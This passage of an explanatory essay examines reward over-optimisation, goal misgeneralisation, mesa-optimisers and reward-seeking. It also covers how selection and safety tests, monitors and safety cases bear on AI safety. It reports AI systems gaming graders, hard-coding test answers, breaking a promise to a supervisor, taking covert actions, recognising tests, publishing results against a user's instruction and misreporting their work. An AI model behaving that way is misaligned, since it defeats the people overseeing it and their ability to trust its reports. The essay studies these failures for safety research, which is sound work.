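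Compared with the other variants, this one was perfectly adapted to the score but not at all to the intended function. The researchers could tell which it was adapted to by reading the code. With an ordinary neural network, they would have had to infer this from its behaviour and internal activity.

Both studies concern systems from 2025, but there is also evidence of newer systems investigating how scoring works. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

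### When the gold standard is a model

Anyone who measures over-optimisation needs a second measure to compare with the proxy, and the second measure can be wrong too.

| Study | What guided training or selection | What the researchers checked it against | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Small reward models | A larger reward model | Faults that the reward models share |
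| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Human preferences, without a separate reward model | GPT-4's judgments | GPT-4's own biases |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward models with up to 4 billion parameters | A reward model with 70 billion | Faults that the reward models share |
| Wen and colleagues | Learned reward models or two easy tests | Answer keys, full sets of tests and people | Errors in the keys and bugs that no test catches |

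If a gold model and its proxy both overrate confident answers, optimisation will make the answers more confident and both scores will rise. An experiment would then record an improvement where a careful reader might see a decline. This is realistic because a proxy is trained on the gold model's choices and will tend to copy its faults. A gold model with 70 billion parameters instead of 6 billion may have fewer such faults, but the experiment still wouldn't detect the ones that remain.

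Gao and colleagues note that their experiments cover only the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from. The labels may also differ from what people actually want, for example when a rater chooses an answer that only appears to do what was asked. A policy trained on human labels can exploit both mismatches, so the distance at which the gold score peaked can't serve as a safe limit for RLHF with human raters, even for a model of the same size.

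Adding noise to the labels doesn't fully imitate people either. Aouad and colleagues added random noise, which averages out over many comparisons. If most raters share a misconception, the reward model would only learn it more accurately from more data from the same raters. The paper's formula for the value of additional comparisons may therefore be too optimistic where raters tend to make the same mistakes.

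Answer keys and full sets of tests avoid some of these problems, since nobody used them to train the reward models. Three to five people, working without a time limit, agreed on the answer keys that Wen and colleagues used, so the keys are much more reliable than a three-minute judgment. But such measures exist mainly for questions with definite answers. They would have helped little with the GPT-4o update, where the problem was how the model treated people, or with a summary that gets every fact right but leaves out what the writer most wanted to know.

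## Does a system selected for an objective come to pursue it?

The over-optimised models in these experiments became very good at getting high scores, but they may not have been aiming for them. A summariser that pads its summaries may just have a habit of writing at length. Or it may write at length because it expects long summaries to score higher, in which case it would switch to short ones if it learned that the scoring had changed. Training could have produced either summariser, and nobody could tell from the summaries which one it was until the scoring changed.

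Here, a system pursues an outcome if it acts as it does because the action leads to that outcome, and would act differently if a different action led to it. By this definition, only the summariser that would switch is pursuing a high score. The definition depends on what the system would do in circumstances that may never have come up in training, whereas Butlin's account of goals depends on how the system learned.

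### Optimised for an objective, or optimising for it?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what something has been optimised to do from what it optimises for. The paper uses the word "optimiser" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Something can therefore produce good results without being an optimiser. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched through possible designs for one that would, although the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

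Learning algorithms are optimisers in this sense because they search through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. The network it produces might also run a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion it uses is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion led to good performance in training.

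Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want. A reward model that overrates long summaries is an outer alignment failure. Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's objective match the base objective. If the summariser compared possible summaries and chose the one that sounded most confident, inner alignment would have failed, even if the reward model were perfect.

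Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that pursued red things would have earned the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent might go to a door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

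Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about organisms, which he says execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. The frog that snaps at a pellet is acting on a reflex that usually fed its ancestors, without calculating how to leave more descendants. Humans do make plans, but usually to get a meal, a friendship or a promotion rather than to spread their genes.

Search may not be the only way to steer towards an outcome. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. A network might have thousands of learned rules that together get it to a door from almost anywhere, without comparing two plans. It would not be a mesa-optimiser, but assuming that it wanted to reach doors would predict its behaviour well. Researchers can test for this sort of pursuit without finding a search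 process inside the network. They separate two outcomes that coincided in training and see which one the system pursues.

### When the coin moves

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2022, using a video game called CoinRun. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this result as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

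The agent could still get through the levels, so it had kept its skill. The reward was also well specified, since the agent received it for exactly what the researchers wanted. But the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. The result doesn't show precisely what the agent was pursuing, because a habit of running to the right would look the same as a desire to reach the end. Only a level that ended somewhere else could distinguish the two.

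*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar behaviour in other games, including one where the agent looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. Policies did well on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal coincided. On levels that separated the two, the results suggested that policies that missed the intended goal could still pursue the proxy, although the proxy was never used in training. A policy that simply could not play the new levels competently would have done badly on both goals.

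Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In some training runs the correct answer was always option A, while in others its position varied. Either way, the models earned the correctness reward only when they answered correctly. The test used 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

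After training with the correct answer in varied positions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right. When the answer had always been A in training, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, roughly the score from always choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems and seldom used the shortcut, although it would have earned the same reward. The reward therefore did not determine which rule a model learned.

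The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Sometimes the reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong one, usually A. The table shows how often this happened on the test, as judged by another language model that read the reasoning. "Retrained" models were first trained with the right answer always at A, then for 200 more steps with its position varied.

| Model | Varied positions | Always A | Retrained |
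|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

After training on A, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29% and the 3-billion-parameter model 19% on a simpler check that looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both checks show that some models had stopped using the result even though they could still do the mathematics.

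Always choosing A is hardly a goal, because it takes no skill, whereas the CoinRun agent needed skill to reach the end of a level. These models are more like organisms executing an adaptation than planners with the wrong objective. The habit still spread to new situations. On 50 questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on A chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after varied training. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model one choice between a harmful act and honest work, and sampled its answer 50 times. The model chose by letter rather than by harm, picking the harmful act 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B.

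### Does reward become the goal?

A system would pursue its training objective most directly if it wanted reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems that want reward. In his view, reward is better understood as shaping a system's dispositions than as something the system learns to want.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processes that were active just before each press, which were recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but by then its dispositions concern rubbish. If it pressed the button, it would train itself to press buttons instead of tidying, so a robot that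 wants rubbish in bins has a reason to leave the button alone.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favour systems that want reward over systems that want something that always went with it. If the robot earned reward only when it reached a bin, and the bin was always the only red object in the room, then a robot that wanted reward, one that wanted to reach bins and one that wanted to reach red objects would all have done equally well. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as the robot trying every possible action, including seizing the button.

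Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Most of the cheating developers see doesn't meet this definition, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program may just be trying to pass the tests. Turner also points out that a model almost never rewrote its own reward function when Anthropic gave it opportunities to do so.

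The argument is weaker for a language model than for the robot, which starts with no knowledge of reward. A language model is trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader would score highly, and this increases its reward, training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner now accepts this point, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward optimisers.

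The reply is stronger when a model trains on thousands of different tasks, because working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, unlike a habit that suits only one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes this argument and tests it. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

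A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues its developers' approval whenever the grader and developers prefer the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs about these preferences so that they conflicted. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the leadership's. The documents never described how AI systems behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

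The researchers used this indirect method for two reasons. A capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test and answer accordingly. Also, when the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. To check the method, the researchers tried it on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

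The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional EU law. How they weighed those three against one another changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

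Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep its promise or break it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

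For the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13 = 6.7 after it read documents describing a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 0.09/0.91 = 0.10 after it read documents describing one that rewarded honesty. These odds differ by a factor of about 68, compared with only about 2 for the early version. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise nearly as often as it did when the grader was described as rewarding task completion. Its behaviour changed when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task completed.

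Models that had learned to cheat on tests in training were also more sensitive to the grader. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning until it cheated. Learning to cheat raised the shift for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. Some evidence also comes from the internals of newer models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

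These results are the best evidence against Turner's expectation, but they don't show that o3 had become a reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version usually gave up the task. That looks like choosing reward over completion, but documents about honesty may also have made honesty more prominent in its thinking. The increase over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Turner is still right that selection for reward doesn't have to produce a system that pursues reward, but it is less clear that training on many tasks usually won't produce one.

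### Several motives, one training record

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to reason about which motives training favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, written by one of them, explains it further. The model concerns cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's thinking that drive its actions. The hypothesis is that a pattern is more likely to influence the system's behaviour after release if it causes actions that lead training to keep it.

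The post names three kinds of pattern that could do very well:

- Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence over the system, or want something that leads closely to this, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term aim, and try to keep their influence because it will help them achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of smaller aims and habits that happened to score well on the training tasks.

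Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the easiest way to pass the tests is to hard-code the expected answers. A fitness-seeker would do this for the reward. A schemer would do it because a high-scoring model is more likely to be released. A kludge might do it because the trick has worked on similar tasks. The training record would be the same for all three. After release, the fitness-seeker might look for new ways to get reward, and the schemer might try to disable oversight. The kludge would probably keep using its old tricks, and would be less likely to follow an unfamiliar strategy competently.

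If the motives cause the same behaviour throughout training, selection can't choose between them. Suppose that before looking at the training record, we give a kludge a probability of 70%, a reward-seeker 25% and a schemer 5%. If all three would certainly have produced this record, the record leaves those probabilities unchanged. But if the training tasks were so varied that a kludge had only a 10% chance of doing this well, the weights become 0.07, 0.25 and 0.05. Dividing by their total of 0.37 raises the probability of a reward-seeker to about 68%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

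The result therefore depends heavily on the prior probabilities, which reflect what kind of system the training process tends to produce, regardless of how well it scores. One goal that applies to every task may be simpler for a network to learn than hundreds of separate habits. But the habits may already exist, since pretraining gives a model many ways of behaving before it earns any reward. Pretraining text also influences what kind of reward-seeker a model could become. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* points out that people usually write about an AI model as one thing with one name, not as thousands of separate conversations. A model that thought of itself this way might seek reward for all its copies rather than just for its current task.

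The order of training matters too. Developers may train a model to have a stable character before most of its reinforcement learning, which could make it identify with all its copies before it learns to seek reward. If an early motive already leads to high-scoring behavior, training puts little pressure on the model to develop another. Similarly, a circuit that forms first can reduce the error that would have trained a competing circuit. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes an extreme case in which training never deletes the circuits a network learns early, so predicting the final network requires knowing the order in which it learned things. In the opposite case, training often replaces old circuits, and repeated runs produce similar networks regardless of what they learned first.

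Mishra and colleagues' retrained models offer some evidence that the order of training matters. They finished with the same sort of training as the models that had only seen varied positions, but some behaved differently. Two of the retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. The retraining lasted only 200 steps, and longer retraining might have removed this tendency. The 3-billion-parameter model had almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning after the same number of steps.

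According to the post, the most important thing the behavioural selection model leaves out is how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, and that reflection might be their main cause. The post also predicts that motives will change after release if AI systems begin to remember more and learn from one another, as human motives have changed through culture.

### The argument from human evolution

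Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use human history to argue that a system selected for one thing can end up wanting other things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex, affection and status rather than descendants above all. Those desires tended to lead to descendants in the conditions where they evolved. After people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, many chose to enjoy sex without having children and sweet food without the nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's desires to have a similarly loose connection to its training.

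Hubinger and colleagues use the same example but rely on it less. In their terms, evolution is a base optimiser that produced brains, which are mesa-optimisers with objectives of their own. They add in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and offer it mainly to illustrate their concepts. Critics have since objected to different parts of the argument.

**Learning within a lifetime.** Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that evolution had only coarse control over what people want. Genes help build a brain and its basic sources of pleasure and pain, but the brain learns most of its detailed wiring from experience. The human genome has about three billion base pairs and the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so genes couldn't specify them one by one. Evolution also can't correct a brain that is learning to want the wrong thing, because it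 can only affect which genes become more common in later generations. Gradient descent, in contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network after each batch of examples. On this view, training an AI is more like a child's learning than like evolution, and evolution is more like choosing a network's design and reward.

This weakens the analogy considerably. A parent who sees a child being cruel can step in at once, and a developer who sees a model flattering users can change the reward. But fine control doesn't help if nobody notices that two objectives differ. The CoinRun researchers could adjust every parameter of their agent, and it still learned to run past the coin. Learning within a lifetime also doesn't generally make people pursue the signals that trained them. A child who enjoys playing with a dog usually comes to love the dog, not the activity in her brain's reward system. This fits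 Turner's account of training better than the view that a system comes to pursue its training objective.

**Fitness as a measure of selection.** Kaj Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of selection and not its target. Selection may favour thick fur in a cold place and keen eyesight in an open one, and fitness is the number we use to describe how well the animals do in each. It isn't another trait that selection could favour, so on this view it is odd to complain that humans failed to acquire it. A better question is whether people still pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as eating well, finding partners and caring for children. For the most part they do, which makes human evolution look more like a success.

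Sotala's distinction fits the Price equation, where fitness, w, only records how much each type multiplied. Training reward is also a measure, so if it is wrong to expect humans to want fitness, it may be wrong to expect a model to want reward. This supports the claim that selection for an objective needn't produce pursuit of it. An important difference is that language models have a concept of reward, while selection could in principle have favoured a desire for as many descendants as possible, but our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness on which to base it.

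**Human reproductive success.** Jacob Cannell points out that there are more than eight billion people but only hundreds of thousands of chimpanzees. This would be surprising if human brains had objectives that conflicted badly with reproductive fitness. The evolution of human intelligence could even count as a success for alignment, since it produced a much more powerful optimiser and reproductive success increased.

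That is a fair reply to anyone who says that human desires have been a disaster for human genes, at least so far. But an organism can spread its genes without pursuing that goal. Chickens outnumber people by more than two to one because people breed and feed them, not because chickens are better at planning for descendants. The population figures also describe only the conditions up to now, and success can end when conditions change, as it did for the CoinRun agent when the coin was moved.

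Katja Grace questions whether people have given up on fitness. Many people go to great trouble to have children and hope their families will continue after they die. A couple with two children may also do more for their descendants in the long run than a couple with ten they can't look after. So using contraception doesn't prove that people don't care about their descendants.

Testing how much people care about fitness itself requires separating it from the things that usually go with it, as the CoinRun test separated the coin from the end of the level. Donating sperm can give a man genetic children without the work of raising them, but few men make it a priority. Adoptive parents raise children who don't carry their genes, and many love them as much as any parent could. These cases suggest that people mostly value having and raising children rather than spreading their genes. This is still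 close to fitness, much closer than a taste for ice cream. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists the wish for children, along with status and curiosity, among several motives that vary from person to person despite a shared evolutionary past.

Part of the dispute comes from comparing people with different alternatives on different measures.

| People today compared with | Measure | Result |
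|---|---|---|
| Other great apes | Number alive | Far ahead |
| Chickens | Number alive | Behind |
| Distant human ancestors | Surviving children per woman | Roughly equal |
| People who did everything possible to have more descendants | Surviving children per woman | Far behind |
| People who didn't care about descendants at all | Willingness to give things up for descendants | Ahead, by an amount that varies from person to person |

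The third result may seem surprising, because women in the past gave birth to many more children than women do today. But the human population grew very slowly for most of its history, so on average only about two of each woman's children can have survived to become parents. The world average today is a little over two births per woman, and most of those children survive. The fourth result can be just as striking. A family line that averages 2.2 surviving children per woman grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, or about 1.6 over five generations. With eight surviving children per woman, it would grow by a factor of four in each generation, or about 1,000 over five.

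Cannell's case relies on the first comparison, and Yudkowsky and Soares's on something like the fourth. Both can be correct, because people can be well adapted compared with other apes and still fall far short of what they could do if they tried. Only the last row measures how much people pursue the objective, and it supports neither extreme. Most people care about having descendants to some extent, but few care about it above everything else.

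Human evolution still shows that selection on one measure can produce capable planners that mostly plan for other things, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It is only one case, since all humans share the same evolutionary history. Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, could train many models with the same reward, and some learned the shortcut while others solved the problems. The analogy with evolution could also mislead if used to predict what an AI system will pursue. Humans evolved with no concept of genetic fitness, which is one reason they didn't come to pursue it, whereas the late version of o3 had a concept of a grader and changed its behaviour to suit one.

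## What does a record of selection show about safety?

Developers might not need to know what a model is pursuing if selection has already removed its harmful behaviour. Someone who takes this view could argue as follows:

1. Training and testing selected this system for doing well on metric M.
2. Harmful behaviour lowers a system's score on M.
3. People will use the system in conditions like those in which the selection took place.
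4. Harmful behaviour came up often enough during selection for the low scores to remove it.
5. Therefore, the system will rarely behave harmfully in use.

A record of selection establishes only the first statement, so the argument needs separate evidence for the next three. Calling the system "adapted to M" wouldn't supply that evidence. That claim also depends on an objective, a reference class and an environment, and the safest of five models may still be dangerous.

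The link between M and harm often fails because M doesn't cover the harm at all. Suppose developers reward a software-repair agent whenever the repaired program passes its tests. An agent that also deletes a customer's backups gets the same reward as one that leaves them alone, so the reward does nothing to weaken the habit. If deleting the backups frees disk space that the repair needs, training will strengthen the habit.

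Even with a good metric, test results may not hold when conditions change. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system with a misgeneralised goal can behave as intended during training and safety testing, then behave differently once people start using it. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests in which the coin stayed at the end of the level.

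### A million clean trials

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies set out the evidence for a product's safety in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases for AI in 2024, wrote that such an argument should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

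Testing can supply a bound of this kind. If a system fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After a million trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 in a million. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true rate may be zero, but the trials can't rule out 3 in a million, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion clean trials.

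Whether 3,000 failures matter depends on what they are. Nobody would withdraw a summariser for writing that many clumsy sentences, but deleting that many databases would be a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the million trials consist of 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 answers to each. If the prompt determines whether the system fails, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. The bound applies only while conditions stay the same, so a million error-free summaries of Reddit posts put no bound on the rate of mistakes about legal contracts.

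Rarity also limits what selection can do, because training can't directly penalise an output that never appears. The Reddit summariser trained on about a million episodes. A harmful output with a one-in-a-million probability per episode would have had a 37% chance of never appearing in that training, and one with a one-in-ten-million probability a 90% chance.

Selection might also change behavior that it doesn't directly reward or penalize. A model that loses reward for small lies may also tell fewer large ones, if the same tendency causes both. But harmful behavior can spread this way too, as when an Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tests and then misbehaved elsewhere.

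Some harmful behaviour is rare in training because the systems aren't yet capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. When employees began to use it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, its user told it to post its results only to Slack, but it published them on a public website because a benchmark's instructions asked for this. Earlier models had given up on publishing when they met an obstacle, so there had been no such behaviour to select against. OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

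### When a test becomes a selection pressure

Developers can respond by building safety tests that provoke the rare behaviour. These tests make failures common enough to study, but they also become a selection pressure once developers discard or retrain the models that fail.

Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate systems. Twenty are sound, meaning they would behave safely in use, and all of these pass. The other 80 are unsound, but 10% of them pass anyway. Of the 28 systems that pass, 20 are sound, so testing has raised the share of sound systems from 20% to 71%.

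The eight unsound systems that remain are the ones whose faults this test can't detect. Running it again probably won't remove them, and if the developer builds the next generation from all 28, the new systems may inherit whatever let those eight pass.

Now suppose the developer trains the candidates on the test before using it. This might teach unsound systems to pass without making them sound, or it might correct the underlying fault in some of them. The table compares these possibilities. In the last three rows, 60% of the systems that are still unsound pass.

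| Effect of training on the test | Sound systems, all of which pass | Unsound systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the test | 20 | 8 of 80 | 71% |
| Unsound systems only learn to pass | 20 | 48 of 80 | 29% |
| 40 unsound systems become sound | 60 | 24 of 40 | 71% |
| 60 unsound systems become sound | 80 | 12 of 20 | 87% |

If training only teaches systems to pass the test, a system that passes is more likely to be unsound than sound. If training repairs half of the unsound systems, a pass is exactly as strong evidence of soundness as before, and the developer has three times as many sound systems. So training on safety failures can be justified even though it may make the test less informative.

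However, training makes the test worse at distinguishing sound systems from unsound ones. Before training, a sound system was ten times as likely to pass as an unsound one. After training, it is only about 1.7 times as likely in each of the last three rows. The developer can't tell from the pass rate alone how many systems training has repaired without knowing exactly how often unsound systems pass, and in practice developers never know this.

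A second test can help if nobody has trained on it. Suppose unsound systems have a 10% chance of passing it, whether or not they passed the first. In the worst row of the table, about five of the 48 unsound systems would pass, and sound systems would make up 81% of those passing both tests, up from 29% of those passing the first. The improvement would be smaller if the two tests tended to miss the same flaws.

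### Did the systems become sounder?

There is evidence of both the good and the bad effect. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

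This could be a real fix, but OpenAI warned that the models might have become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test belongs in the second row of the table. Some rare, serious failures also remained. A rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million similar cases. However, the researchers designed these tests to bring out such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

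OpenAI's long-running model provides better evidence that training on failures can help outside the test. The company built new evaluations from failures it had seen during internal use, and found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that one cause of the failures was that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. Forgetting an instruction causes trouble in real work as well as in tests, so correcting it should help in both.

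The evidence isn't conclusive, since OpenAI reported the improvement without figures and introduced closer monitoring and more user control at about the same time. But it is the right kind of evidence, because the company looked at what happened in use and not only at scores on the evaluations it had been trying to improve.

### Measures that developers keep out of training

Developers can protect some measures by not rewarding models for doing well on them. The best-known example is a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it acts. People and automated monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If reward also depends on the reasoning, training could favour reasoning that looks harmless without improving the actions that follow.

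In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, and developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests.

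The guidelines treat other measures differently. Under them, for example, graders should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, so OpenAI wants to train against reward hacking directly. This makes sense if developers have another way to find the reward hacking that graders miss. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could find it, but only if the monitor's verdicts aren't used to set the reward.

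Keeping a measure out of training can be hard. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning, and it investigated the effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a case in which the affected model has misaligned goals. Redwood thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. A bigger problem might be that training had suppressed other evidence of misalignment.

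Developers can also select models using a measure that isn't part of the reward. Suppose a developer trains an unsound model, finds that it fails a held-out test, changes the training data and tries again. If every version is unsound and has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To interpret the final model's pass, readers need to know how many earlier versions failed and what the developer changed between them.

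Tests from outside the company reduce this problem, since developers can't adjust a model to a test they haven't seen. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a larger arrangement from November 2026, in which OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations:

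- Apollo Research will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

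Apollo is asking about the history of selection, and its assessors will have access to training data and saved checkpoints as well as finished models. Transluce's work is relevant to whether the tests cover enough of what could go wrong. Critics, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, object that the assessors will have much less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks. thezvi also notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. These objections seem fair, but even a short outside assessment can find a fault that the developer's own tests miss because models were selected for passing them.

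### Selection at release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond the task its user had authorised.

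Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. A model that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because the user doesn't want it to go further. The reports don't establish that selection for finishing tasks caused the problem, and OpenAI planned to investigate. The problem would be an understandable result of rewarding completion more reliably than restraint.

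The cancellation is a clear case of selection between whole systems. OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor and withheld the new one because of its results on safety tests. By contrast, with the GPT-4o update of 2025, the company had let favourable results from users outweigh its testers' doubts.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Selection therefore removed one descendant of the base model but not the base model itself. If OpenAI uses the two failed evaluations both to guide the new training and to decide whether to release the next version, a pass will be weaker evidence than the original failure was. OpenAI would learn more from tests of honesty and restraint that it didn't use in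 the retraining.

Developers also select among training runs before there is a finished model to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This is sensible as long as the behaviour that matters shows up at the smaller scale. It might not, because the long-running model's worst behaviour depended on a persistence that earlier models lacked.

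By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that models and their safeguards must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also said the company evaluates how easily monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour, both during training and before deployment. Several reviews are better than one if they can fail independently, but if they all rely on the same evaluations, a model that passes the first will tend to pass the rest.

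### Families of models

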